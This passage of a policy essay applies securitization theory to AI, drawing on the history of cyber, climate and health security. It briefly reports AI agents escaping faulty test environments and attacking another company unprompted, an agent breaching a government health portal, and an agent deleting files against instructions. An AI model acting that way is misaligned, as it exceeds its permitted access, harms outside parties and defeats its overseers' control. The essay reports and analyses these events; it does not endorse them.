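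The government's current treatment of new models falls between the two. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced models, would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If AI companies wait for permission that no statute requires, they have fewer protections than drug companies do.

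### Where AI stands

The verdict depends on the audience and on what is supposed to be in danger.

| Audience | The nation as referent object | Humanity as referent object |
|---|---|---|
| American public | Unclear from these polls, which asked about other things | Widespread worry, but no evidence of consent to exceptional measures |
| US Congress | Politicized; many members are alarmed about China | Politicized; members have proposed emergency powers but enacted none |
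| US executive | Partly securitized, through the June directive and secret testing standards | Not securitized |
| Chinese leadership | Hard to judge, because few rules bind it in the first place | Warnings in official publications, but no accepted limits on AI |
| European Commission | Ordinary regulation with some security aims | Ordinary regulation, although its president has repeated the extinction statement |

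Substantial political effects alone are too weak a test of securitization. By that test, AI would count as securitized in most of these cells, since it has led to bills, new government bodies and talks between presidents. But pensions have led to all of those too.

The more serious objection is that nobody has securitized AI, even in Washington. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein found three passages on the dangers of AI in the US intelligence agencies' annual list of threats for 2026, none of which mentioned extinction or superintelligence. He also cites a RAND report for the Department of Homeland Security, which describes AI as adding "entropy and chaos" to existing problems. If national security professionals see AI mainly as something that makes old threats worse, the securitizing moves have not persuaded them. The June directive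 lasted only 18 days and affected one company, Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration. Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out. On this view, the administration was using security law to pursue that dispute.

Klippenstein's evidence supports the verdict about humanity but is weaker on the nation. Officials can use exceptional measures against something that only makes hacking easier, as they apparently did in June. The feud may well be real, but Wæver's theory does not require the speaker to be sincere, so a security claim made as a pretext still counts. The best argument against calling AI securitized is that the order's own author withdrew it in less than three weeks, so it did not change the rules for long. The evidence therefore supports "partly" at most.

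The FRONTIER Act would make a second order like this harder to issue, though perhaps not by much. A commerce secretary who wanted to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe would have to use the new procedure, with its hearing and expiry date, but one who cited foreign access to sensitive technology might still be able to send a private letter.

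## What security framing did to cyberspace policy

Governments have treated computer networks as a security matter for about thirty years, long enough to show the benefits and harms of that framing. The first warnings came from scientists, as they did with AI. In 1991 an American scientific board wrote that a terrorist might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb", and complained that most people did not grasp the danger. It repeated the complaint in 2002, in a report subtitled *Pay Now or Pay Later*.

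In 1998 the Copenhagen School saw no need for a cyber sector alongside the military, economic and other sectors, because hacking seemed to have no cascading effects on them. By 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum thought cyber security had become a sector of its own, partly because they disagreed with this reasoning.

Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that speakers securitize a computer network because of what depends on it, never for its own sake. Speakers warn that its failure would bring down banks, power stations or armies, which ties the network to the economy, society and the state. On this view, cyber security is computer security plus securitization, and its links to other sectors define it.

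The Copenhagen School could reply that something connected to every sector is a feature of all of them, not a separate sector. This disagreement matters little. Hansen and Nissenbaum's lasting contribution was to describe three forms of security talk that are especially prominent in cyber security.

### Disasters, passwords and experts

Buzan introduced the term *hypersecuritization* in 2004 for "a tendency both to exaggerate threats and to resort to excessive countermeasures". Hansen and Nissenbaum removed exaggeration from the definition because an analyst can't call a threat exaggerated without knowing how large the real one is, which securitization theorists don't try to judge. Hansen and Nissenbaum also pointed out that people call a warning exaggerated when it has failed to persuade them, so the label partly reflects whether the securitizing move succeeded.

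Under their definition, a warning is hypersecuritization if it describes many severe failures happening almost at once, each setting off others, on a scale never seen before. For a 1996 exercise, for example, the research organization RAND imagined Russians looting Western banks, viruses crashing planes and trains, power failures at airbases, and manipulated stock markets. The new definition also lets researchers study Amodei's fear of a swarm of agents taking over the internet without first deciding whether he exaggerates.

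Most securitizing actors can point to a past disaster, as people who warned of nuclear war during the Cold War could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who warned about hackers in the 1990s had no comparable precedent, so they borrowed one from military history and spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, was still using a version of the phrase in 2012. The phrase implies, among other things, that a foreign state will strike by surprise and that the armed forces should respond. Hansen and Nissenbaum note that the lack of a precedent helps both sides. Sceptics can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while those giving the warnings can describe a disaster so large that ignoring it seems reckless.

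*Everyday security practices* connect the disaster to things people already know. They are different from the routine work of officials that Bigo studied. Someone whose credit card number has been stolen will find it easier to believe that hackers could loot a bank. Even people without computers depend on them. In June 2007, 20,000 Danes did not get their medication because a server failed at the agency that routed prescriptions to pharmacies. Governments also ask individuals for help. In his 2003 cyber strategy, President Bush told Americans to secure the part of cyberspace they owned. This makes every careless user a potential danger, because an attacker can use an infected home computer against others without its owner noticing. FBI officials have even suggested driving licences for computer owners.

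*Technification* means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can settle, and so as politically neutral. Cyber security is easy to present this way because few people can judge a claim about a flaw in a control system, and companies and armies keep much of the evidence secret. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore warn against confusing technification with desecuritization. If a minister stops talking about cyberwar and leaves everything to engineers, the issue is no longer treated as an emergency, but the public still has no say in it.

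### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many of the country's ethnic Russians saw this as an attack on their status. Police arrested 1,300 people in the protests that followed, and one person died. Then floods of internet traffic, much of it from hijacked computers, knocked out the websites of the president, parliament, government agencies, news media and the two largest banks. Someone posted a fake apology from the prime minister and added a Hitler moustache to his photograph.

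Estonia's defence minister called the cyberattacks "a national security situation", another official called them a kind of terrorism, and *The New York Times* called them the first real war in cyberspace. Estonia's most important audience was NATO, whose Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Estonia's allies did not accept that Article 5 applied. Nobody could prove that the Russian state was responsible, the attackers had not broken into the systems that run electricity or traffic, and, as Britain's *Daily Mail* observed, no one had died.

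Hansen and Nissenbaum count this as a partial success. NATO sent experts, adopted a policy on cyber defence, and in 2008 backed a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The centre is weaker evidence than it looks because Estonia had proposed it in 2004, three years before the attacks, though the attacks probably sped it up. But in 2014 NATO's leaders agreed that a cyber-attack could trigger Article 5 after all, so an analyst who had judged the Estonian move a failure in 2007 would have had to revise that judgement.

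The security framing also did political harm inside Estonia. Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that once officials described the hackers as terrorists, the question became how to defend the servers, and the complaints of the Russian-speaking minority had no place in the account the government gave to the foreign press.

### Cyber-doom and what came instead

In *Beyond Cyber Doom* (2011), Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, compared the disaster scenarios with the history of blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing. People had rarely panicked during these events, and societies had usually coped better than planners expected. He thought the scenario writers had wrongly assumed that society was as fragile as its technology. He also worried that officials who prepare for a digital catastrophe will prefer military responses and central control to repairing systems and helping local people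 cope. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), which cites Lawson, draws a parallel with the inflated threats before the Iraq War and warns that outside influence can lead to unnecessary federal spending.

Large attacks did follow. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and in 2016 others stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, count both among the events that fit the earlier warnings. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, came closer to a cascade. It spread within hours to companies around the world and stopped work at ports and drug factories. An American estimate put the damage at about $10 billion.

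The attacks support both the warnings about what hackers could do and Lawson's view of what would happen next. Ukrainian engineers restored the power within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand, much as the chief engineer in the invented case said her staff could. As Lacy and Prince point out, earlier speculation about digital disaster also left out an important type of attack, attempts to influence another country's politics through hacking and social media, as in the 2016 American election.

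None of this settles whether the warnings were exaggerated, because they may have prevented some of the damage. Burton (2020) notes that cyber fears intensified around the millennium, especially because of the Y2K bug, a fault that could make older computers misread the year 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger was small to begin with. If warnings about AI lead to precautions and no catastrophe follows, people will have the same argument about them.

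### More money, and more unrepaired flaws

Securitizing cyberspace helped bring in a great deal of money. President Obama asked Congress for $19 billion for cyber security in his 2017 budget, over a third more than the year before. The US armed forces had a Cyber Command by 2010, and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed in 2018. Some of this would have happened anyway. Banks and shops had moved online and criminals had followed them, so governments would have had to spend more on protecting computers even without the idea of cyberwar. The security framing probably had a larger effect on who was in charge. Veale and Brown (2020), in *Cybersecurity*, report that the strong association of the term "cybersecurity" with defence agencies led to concern about inappropriate securitization of government programmes.

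Secrecy made the drawbacks of security framing harder to see. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting telephone and internet data on an enormous scale. Delaney writes in *Cybersecurity and the Administrative National Security State* that the disclosures led to court challenges, reports from two government review groups and proposals in Congress. Ordinary politics worked reasonably well, but only after a leak made the programmes public.

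In 2014 Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a Swiss security scholar, argued that governments were making cyberspace less secure in the name of national security. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Keeping it secret leaves the agency's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Dunn Cavelty traced this to the choice of referent object. Governments wanted to protect the state and its infrastructure, and gave little thought to the security of the people who used the network.

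Events in 2017 supported her argument. The NSA had known of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and had built a tool to exploit it. Hackers obtained the tool and published it that April. The tool helped the WannaCry attack spread in May, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, and helped the NotPetya attack spread in June. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so organizations that hadn't installed it share the blame. Still, a national security agency had built a tool used in one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history.

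Richard Clarke, a former White House security official who took the prospect of a digital Pearl Harbor seriously, shared Dunn Cavelty's complaint. Lacy and Prince quote him and Robert Knake, who wrote in 2010 that the United States was preparing for offensive cyber war while continuing policies that made it impossible to defend the country.

The same conflict of interest could arise with AI. President Trump's June 2026 order made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are dangerously good at hacking, and the NSA has uses for such models. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly securitized powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, then restricted them and deployed them themselves. People who securitize AI because they want less of it may therefore give an intelligence agency the best hacking models and a reason to keep quiet about the flaws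 those models find.

So far, alarm about AI has led officials to tell CAISI, the American AI testing body, to stop publishing, but it has not brought CAISI anything like the resources that cyber security received. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls this too small to assess models systematically. CISA, the cyber security agency, had a budget of nearly $3 billion in 2024, though the comparison exaggerates the gap because CISA does much more than test products.

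### The three forms in talk about AI

| Form | Cyber security | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersecuritization | Hackers bring down banks, transport and power together | Agents hijack the internet, and the economy fails with it |
| Everyday security practices | Stolen card numbers, infected home computers | Scam calls in a relative's cloned voice, workers who give an agent their passwords |
| Technification | Computer scientists decide what is secure | Model testers and intelligence officials decide which models are dangerous |

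The cascading scenarios used in cyberspace policy apply to AI almost unchanged, since hostile AI agents would attack through the same networks. AI can also be cast as the thing to protect in these scenarios. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report recommending that CISA lead the defence of models and data centres against cascading cyberthreats. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools. A company could then warn that AI endangers the country's infrastructure and also receive help because AI is part of that infrastructure.

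Of the features of cybersecurity framing, the appeal to everyday experience carries over least well to AI. A stolen card number is a small version of a looted bank, but a chatbot inventing a court case is a different kind of failure from a machine escaping human control. The invented case may even reassure people, because it makes the chatbot look stupid. AI agents could change this. Someone whose agent deletes files after being told not to has seen a minor case of disobedience, and will probably find stories about a major one easier to believe.

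Reliance on experts carries over to AI too, although AI scientists publicly disagree about extinction risk, which makes it harder to present the issue as purely technical. People who want to calm the alarm also use technification. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports on cybersecurity experts who reject "AI doomer" accounts and say that established controls can largely contain hacking agents. They may well be right about the hacking, but their answer leaves the issue with security engineers, who can't settle whether a company should train such agents or who should pay when one escapes.

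### Has AI had its founding incident?

People who warn about AI can now cite another real event besides the attack on Hugging Face. In June 2026 another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

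The attack on Hugging Face is in one respect better evidence than the attacks on Estonia, because OpenAI itself disclosed what its agents had done, while nobody could prove who was behind the Estonian attacks. The Hugging Face attack also showed that agents can attack outsiders unprompted, which had been largely hypothetical.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent testing failures happened because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted their developers, and that companies could have prevented the failures by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, also rejects the story that AI went rogue, and argues that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Both have a point about the test environments, since better security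 would have kept the agents in. But weak security doesn't explain why agents that got out went on to attack another company.

Scale is a bigger obstacle. Hiroshima showed what one bomb could do to a city, so audiences only had to imagine more bombs. The 2026 incidents were tiny compared with the disasters they are supposed to foreshadow, and the people who cite them seem to know it. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published a commentary calling OpenAI's July disclosure a "warning shot", which implies that the founding incident is still to come. In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, referred to "near misses" and to experts who think a major incident may only be a matter of time. It compares AI with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, much as earlier speakers compared hacking with Pearl Harbor.

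The incidents therefore do for AI roughly what the cyberattacks on Estonia did for cyber security. They make it much more credible that agents will attack without orders, but only slightly more credible that AI could kill everyone. Nobody would survive an extinction to cite it as evidence, so people who warn of it will always have to argue from smaller events. A larger event might also produce bad policy. A Lawfare article warns that if the US government does not prepare now, future jumps in AI capability could provoke dangerous overreactions, with a crackdown as the only option left.

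### "Cybersecurity" in place of an argument

American policymakers now apply the label "cyber security" to problems that have little to do with computer intrusions because the label has become so effective. The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler calls this "cybersecuritization". Her examples include misinformation, antitrust rules and children's safety on social media, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (2026). Her article is forthcoming in the *University of Illinois Law Review* (Berkman Klein Center, *Cybersecurity Mission Creep*, 2026).

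Fidler argues that these issues were important but not existential until policymakers presented them as threats that technology had intensified. Security then seemed to override every other consideration, which made the problems look simpler than they were. This framing also encouraged officials to defer to supposed specialists and their preferred solutions. As a result, the public can't easily see what the government chose or why, and may stop trusting it.

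In October 2026 Fidler and Kristoffersen applied this argument to the AI bills then before Congress. They welcomed the momentum behind the bills but argued that, as Congress debates who should control advanced models, "cybersecurity" can become "a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices".

One such choice is whether to let anyone download a model's weights. Publishing the weights lets universities and small companies study and adapt a model without depending on its maker, but it also lets attackers remove the safeguards. Congress would have to weigh competition and research against the danger of more hacking. If legislators call this a cybersecurity question, they have nearly decided against publication, because hardly anyone wants to help hackers. An intelligence agency will also seem the natural body to make the decision.

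AI agents that break into computers are a cybersecurity problem, unlike antitrust rules, so Fidler's account of mission creep fits the Hugging Face attack badly. But Congress has choices to make even when the cybersecurity label is accurate. For example, Thallam suggests that it could require companies to report incidents. Legislators would then have to decide how quickly companies must report, whether the public may read the reports, and whether victims can use them in court. Security engineers can tell legislators how long it takes to investigate a breach, but they have no special authority on whether a government should wait three months to learn that an agent has been inside its health insurance system.

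## What security framing did to climate policy

Warnings about climate change resemble warnings about AI more closely than warnings about hackers do, because the speakers in both cases often say that humanity is in danger. In 1988 scientists called climate change a threat "second only to a global nuclear war", and the 2023 extinction statement also compared AI with nuclear war. Allan (2017) argues in *Second Only to Nuclear War* that the scientists moved governments in 1988 by making the future look more uncertain and more dangerous, rather than by reducing uncertainty, as people often assume scientists do.

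### Deudney's warning

By 1990, several American writers wanted to redefine national security to include the environment, and Congress had adopted a $200 million proposal to use military facilities for environmental monitoring. The political scientist Daniel Deudney objected that year that national security habits were poorly suited to environmental problems, because armies plan their attacks while people rarely set out to harm the environment. Military organizations are also secretive and centralized, whereas protecting the environment means changing how millions of people farm, build houses and treat waste.

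Deudney granted that appeals to national security create an enviable sense of urgency, but he argued that "the patience of a mobilized populace is rarely long", while environmental problems need permanent changes in behaviour. He added that crash programmes tend to be bad ones, and cited the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, which included a wasteful plan for synthetic fuels. His last objection was that nationalism leads people to blame the wrong culprit. Americans who saw pollution as a security threat might worry more about deforestation in Brazil than about their own.

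*Reading Old Magazines* (2009), from the Washington think tank CNAS, declared that Deudney had lost the argument, pointing out that Congress and the executive branch increasingly required the armed forces to take the environment into account. That shows that officials had adopted the security framing, but Deudney's question was whether it would help the environment. The ozone case gives him some support. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports the scholar Marc Levy's suggestion that the United States acted effectively on ozone in the late 1980s partly because officials treated it as a public health and chemical hazard. Ozone was also an easier problem, since a few companies made the chemicals responsible and could develop substitutes.

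### Fourteen years at the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has 15 members and can impose sanctions or authorize force. Its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) can veto resolutions. All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, whose resolutions mostly don't bind them.

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007, and more than 50 delegations spoke. France called climate change the "number one threat to mankind" (United Nations, *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change*, 2007). China and Pakistan objected mainly to who would make the decisions. China said the Council lacked "professional competence" in the subject, and Pakistan, speaking for the developing countries, complained that the Council was encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. But Papua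 New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, compared the danger to that of guns and bombs and called the Council "the paramount international forum available to us" (United Nations, 2007).

In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution asking the UN secretary-general to make climate risk a central part of how the organization prevents conflicts. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, and 12 Security Council members voted for it on 13 December, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* gives the members' stated reasons.

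| Country | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland and Niger | For | The Council could address climate change with tools it already had |
| United States | For | Only the Council could bring climate risk into peacekeeping |
| Kenya | For, without co-sponsoring | Climate change matters, but passing the text without broad agreement was risky |
| China | Abstained | Rich countries could use the resolution as an excuse to avoid their responsibilities |
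| India | Against | The Council does not work by consensus or reflect developing countries' interests |
| Russia | Against | The text diverted attention from the real causes of conflict, and the UN climate convention was the proper forum |

China's delegate used the theory's term, stressing the need to avoid the "securitization of climate issues". The complaint about rich countries had some substance. Kenya's delegate observed that some of the draft's strongest supporters had recently helped to weaken commitments at the Glasgow climate summit. Still, the draft would have required very little. It contained no emergency powers and would not have stopped rich countries from paying what they had promised.

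Krampe and de Coning predicted that the veto would delay a resolution by "another year or two". Five years later the Council still has not adopted one, and the United States has changed its position. In 2021 its ambassador said that nothing could justify the veto, but in November 2025 the American delegate told the Council that the UN should go "back to basics", according to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*. China, Russia and the United States now all have strong reservations. Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025) notes that the Council has produced only one document on the subject as a whole, a presidential statement from 2011.

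Supporters have made more progress through routine work. An informal group of experts briefs Council members on particular countries, and 11 UN missions now take climate risk into account. DIIS's *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), a Danish policy brief, advises supporters to protect this work rather than seek another general resolution. It also suggests sometimes talking about floods and droughts instead of "climate change" to avoid political resistance.

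Meanwhile, at Vanuatu's initiative, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states owe each other on climate change. The court answered in July 2025 that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* reports that the Assembly endorsed the opinion in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, over American opposition. Neither the opinion nor the vote is binding, but no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.

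### Who gains from calling it security

Arias (2022) argued in *Who Securitizes?* that the countries most likely to make securitizing moves are those that would gain control of the agenda, not necessarily those most threatened. If an issue moves from the General Assembly to the Security Council, 15 states decide it, and five of them have vetoes. An island state that wants help with sea walls and development might then lose its say.

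Arias used a machine learning model to classify every speech on climate change at the UN General Assembly's annual meetings from 1970 to 2014. In a summary for Columbia SIPA, she reports that permanent members of the Security Council were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to present climate change as a security matter, while small island states were 6.4 points less likely. These differences are large, since security concerns made up only a little over 15 percent of the climate debate. However, scholars find climate securitization difficult to define, which is partly why Nakamura and colleagues used her study as a hard case when testing language models.

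The permanent members are split, which their average does not show. China and Russia have resisted since 2007, although they would gain as much control as Britain and France. Arias's explanation is that permanent members also worry about the Council's legitimacy and don't want to push an issue onto its agenda without broad support. That may explain the earlier resistance, but the 2021 draft had 113 co-sponsors, a clear majority of UN members. Support still varied by region. Crisis Group found it highest in Europe, while only 26 of 54 African states co-sponsored the draft.

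Small island states do use security language. At the climate summit in November 2026, the vice president of Seychelles called climate action a matter of national security and "our very survival", according to ABC News' *UK names a climate security envoy as island leaders warn* (2026). In 2009 the Pacific islands proposed a resolution on the security implications of climate change, but they took it to the General Assembly, where they have votes. They seem to want the urgency of the word "security" without handing the issue to the Security Council. If so, Arias is right about their motives, even though her figures understate how much they talk about security.

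### Risk management or failed securitization?

Corry argued that scholars who thought climate change had been securitized had often misread it. Most climate policy is risk-based. Governments set emissions targets decades ahead, revise their plans every few years, and build defences against possible floods, and they seldom suspend any rules to do so.

Methmann and Rothe (2012) noticed the same mismatch between language and policy in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*. Speakers describe an apocalypse, and governments respond with piecemeal, technocratic measures. Methmann and Rothe think this happens because climate politics combines the language of security with the methods of risk management.

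Uchaev and Kvartalnov see a failure instead. They argue that warnings of human extinction imply that humanity's time is limited, while the system of sovereign states is built on the assumption that it will go on indefinitely. In the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, policy makers dealt with this conflict by "eternalizing" climate change, treating it as something humanity could live with permanently.

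The two sides largely agree about what governments did but disagree about what the speakers wanted, which varied from case to case. Ireland and Niger asked the Council to manage a risk, so Corry's account fits them well. But in December 2020 the UN secretary-general asked every government to declare a state of climate emergency until the world reached net zero emissions. Compared with that request, targets and five-yearly plans look like a failed securitization.

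It is also unclear how well risk management has worked. ABC News reports an estimate by Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, that action in the five years after the 2015 Paris Agreement cut projected warming by one degree Celsius. That is a large achievement for policies that used few emergency powers. But the project found that progress has stalled in the five years since, and that the world will warm by 2.6 degrees by the end of the century even if countries keep all their promises. Deudney worried that people mobilized for an emergency would lose patience, but governments can lose momentum on long-term programmes too.

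### After the emergency declarations

In December 2016 Darebin, a council in Melbourne, became the first local government to declare a climate emergency. According to Bailey, nearly 2,000 local authorities in 34 countries have followed, many within a few months in 2019. National parliaments also declared emergencies that year. A state of emergency normally gives a government extra powers, but most of these declarations did not.

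Two cases suggest how little a parliament's declaration of a climate emergency can change. Canada's House of Commons declared one on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline. Britain's House of Commons passed its motion on 1 May 2019, and by the end of June the country had a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. The motion may have made the law easier to pass, but work on the target had already begun. The government had asked its climate advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, and they recommended one the day after the motion.

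Local declarations have a similar problem. *Beyond the words*, an account of a study of Victoria, Australia, on the campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration, reports that 39 of the state's 79 councils had declared a climate emergency by the end of 2022, and that 38 of those 39 belonged to regional climate alliances. If the councils that declared went on to do more than the others, the alliances might explain it better than the declarations. *What next for local government climate emergency declarations* draws on interviews with people involved in declarations in London, and suggests that the declarations served as statements of intent and political gestures as well as a spur to local action.

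Maennig and Rohde, in *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?*, compared changes in electric cars' market share from 2015 to 2023 in German districts that declared an emergency with changes in those that did not. They found no significant difference. Car sales are a rather harsh test, because prices and national subsidies probably influence buyers much more than a local council vote. The comparison does not show whether councils changed their own spending or emissions.

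Emissions inventories are a much duller measure, but they have better evidence behind them. The University of Kansas' *Study finds cities that conducted greenhouse gas emissions inventories moved needle* describes a comparison of 702 American municipalities that had no inventory in 2010. Using satellite data, the researchers linked starting one by 2015 to lower emissions. Cities that count their emissions may already be keener to cut them, but keener cities are probably also more likely to declare emergencies. That should have made the German declarations look more effective than they were.

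### What this predicts for AI

The record of parliaments' climate emergency declarations suggests that declaring an AI emergency would change little by itself. Legislatures already working on AI laws would probably declare first, and they would get credit for bills that were coming anyway. Some would still approve a large new data centre soon after the declaration.

The pattern has begun to repeat with AI at the UN. Britain called the Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023, and Russia's delegate questioned whether the Council should be discussing it. The United States and China lead in AI and both have vetoes, so a binding resolution that restrained either would need its consent. Countries without advanced AI companies have the same reason as the Pacific islands to prefer the General Assembly.

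Deudney's warning about nationalism fits AI even better than it fits pollution. He feared that Americans would worry more about deforestation in Brazil than in their own country. Most members of Congress who talk about the dangers of advanced AI have China in mind, although American companies build the most capable models and an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The comparison is weaker on timing. Climate change builds up over decades, and people lose patience with an emergency that lasts that long. Amodei has warned of a disaster within months, and an emergency measure might last long enough to help with that. If the danger from AI persists for as long as people build it, Deudney's objection applies again.

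Floods and heatwaves are easy to see, and climate scientists agree about their main cause, yet governments have taken few emergency measures. AI has caused little damage on the scale that extinction warnings describe, and its leading scientists disagree about whether it could. A parliament would therefore have less evidence for declaring an AI emergency than it had for declaring a climate emergency. Better evidence might persuade more legislators, but the climate record suggests that it would not be enough to bring about emergency measures.

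Countries have more to gain from breaking an agreement on AI than one on emissions. A country that keeps burning coal while others stop gets cheaper energy but no power over its neighbours, whereas one that keeps building AI might get a decisive military advantage, or its leaders might believe it would. This should make limits on AI harder to negotiate than limits on emissions, unless governments become convinced that nobody could control the most powerful system.

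Climate change and AI differ most in how many people have to change what they do. Almost everyone causes some emissions, so no official can end them by decree. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, which makes it more like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In June 2026, one directive from the US commerce secretary made Anthropic take two of its best models offline. An AI emergency declaration with similar powers could therefore have immediate effects, and legislators would need to read its legal clauses more carefully than most councils had to read those in their climate emergency declarations.

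## What security framing did to global health

Governments that declare a health emergency often close borders, confine people to their homes or send in soldiers, whereas most climate emergency declarations came without emergency powers. Health agencies also keep good records of who paid for what, so researchers can check the common claim that security framing attracts money.

| Case | Securitizing move | Audience | Measures | Effects |
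|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, from 2000 | American and UN officials say AIDS could destabilize states | UN Security Council, donor governments | Advice on testing peacekeepers, then very large aid programmes | Millions of people treated, for several reasons besides security |
| Pandemic influenza, 2005–2011 | Governments prepare for bird flu as a national threat | Legislatures, other countries' health ministries | Stockpiles and advance orders for vaccine | Indonesia withholds virus samples until other states promise something in return |
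| Ebola, 2014 | The Security Council calls the outbreak a threat to peace | Governments with troops and money | Quarantines, a military deployment, emergency funds | Many new treatment units open after the peak |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Leaders declare war on a virus | Parliaments, the public, the Security Council | Lockdowns, rule by decree, export bans | A surge of money that soon fades, and late vaccines for poor countries |

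### AIDS at the Security Council

The Security Council first discussed a health issue as a threat to peace and security on 10 January 2000. Al Gore, the US vice president, presided, and more than 40 people spoke. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000) summarizes their speeches. Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that in the previous year AIDS had killed about ten times as many Africans as armed conflict, and that the loss of teachers, health workers and officials threatened political stability. Zambia's speaker came closest to the Copenhagen School's plot, calling the disease "a threat to our very survival as viable nations".

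Much of the meeting was about money. Mark Malloch Brown, who ran the UN's development programme, said the United States spent $10 billion a year on AIDS with 40,000 new cases, while official spending in Africa was about $165 million for 4 million new cases. Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, wanted between $1 billion and $3 billion a year. He said the world had just found hundreds of billions to deal with "that 'other' virus", the Y2K bug. Namibia's health minister said AIDS was not the Council's business, much as China and Pakistan later said of climate change. She thought the Council could help more by ending Africa's wars.

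That July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1308, its first on a health issue, according to United Nations (2000). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308 (2000)* is much milder than the speeches. It stressed that AIDS "may pose a risk to stability and security", but its requests mostly concerned peacekeepers, who were to receive training and voluntary, confidential testing. It expressed only "keen interest in additional discussion" about treatment for everyone else, and it provided no money and suspended no rules.

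*Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, an article about China, reports that some scholars consider AIDS the first infectious disease that governments and international institutions successfully securitized. It lists three criteria for success: a leader declares an existential threat, the audience accepts the claim, and governments respond by redirecting money or adopting new policies. Almost any successful campaign for a bigger budget would meet the third criterion. UN Security Council Resolution 1308 falls well short of the stricter test, which requires the audience to tolerate rule-breaking.

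McInnes and Rushton (2013), in *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory*, found that the securitization of AIDS succeeded only partially and rested on weak evidence that the disease would make states collapse. *HIV/AIDS, conflict and security in Africa* likewise finds little evidence that HIV threatens states in the traditional sense, although it cut life expectancy and weakened workforces. Botswana had one of the world's highest infection rates, at roughly a quarter of adults, and remained one of Africa's most stable democracies.

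McInnes and Rushton argue that a securitization built on claims about reality can be undermined when a predicted collapse doesn't happen. Analysts may leave open whether a threat is real, but the audience judges it and can change its mind. Those who warned about AIDS would have had a stronger case if they had talked about the deaths, which nobody could dispute.

### PEPFAR and Elbe's dilemma

Much larger sums came three years after the Council meeting, when President George W. Bush announced the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in January 2003. According to *The U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026), a fact sheet from the American health policy organization KFF, direct US aid for HIV rose from $822 million in the 2003 financial year to $5 billion in 2010. The programme reports having saved an estimated 26 million lives.

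Scholars disagree about why the programme was created. A qualitative study called *PEPFAR* traces it to the securitization of health, and names the attacks of 11 September 2001, that year's anthrax scares and the SARS outbreak of April 2003 as catalysts. Bush announced the plan in January 2003, so SARS can't have prompted it, though it may have helped the bill through Congress in May. *She's Married, She's Faithful, She's Dying* gives much of the credit to conservative Christians. *Exceptional epidemics* highlights activists who, at a conference in Durban in 2000, demanded affordable drugs for everyone. Total development aid was also growing, from $53.6 billion in 2000 to $61.1 billion in 2003, according to *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*.

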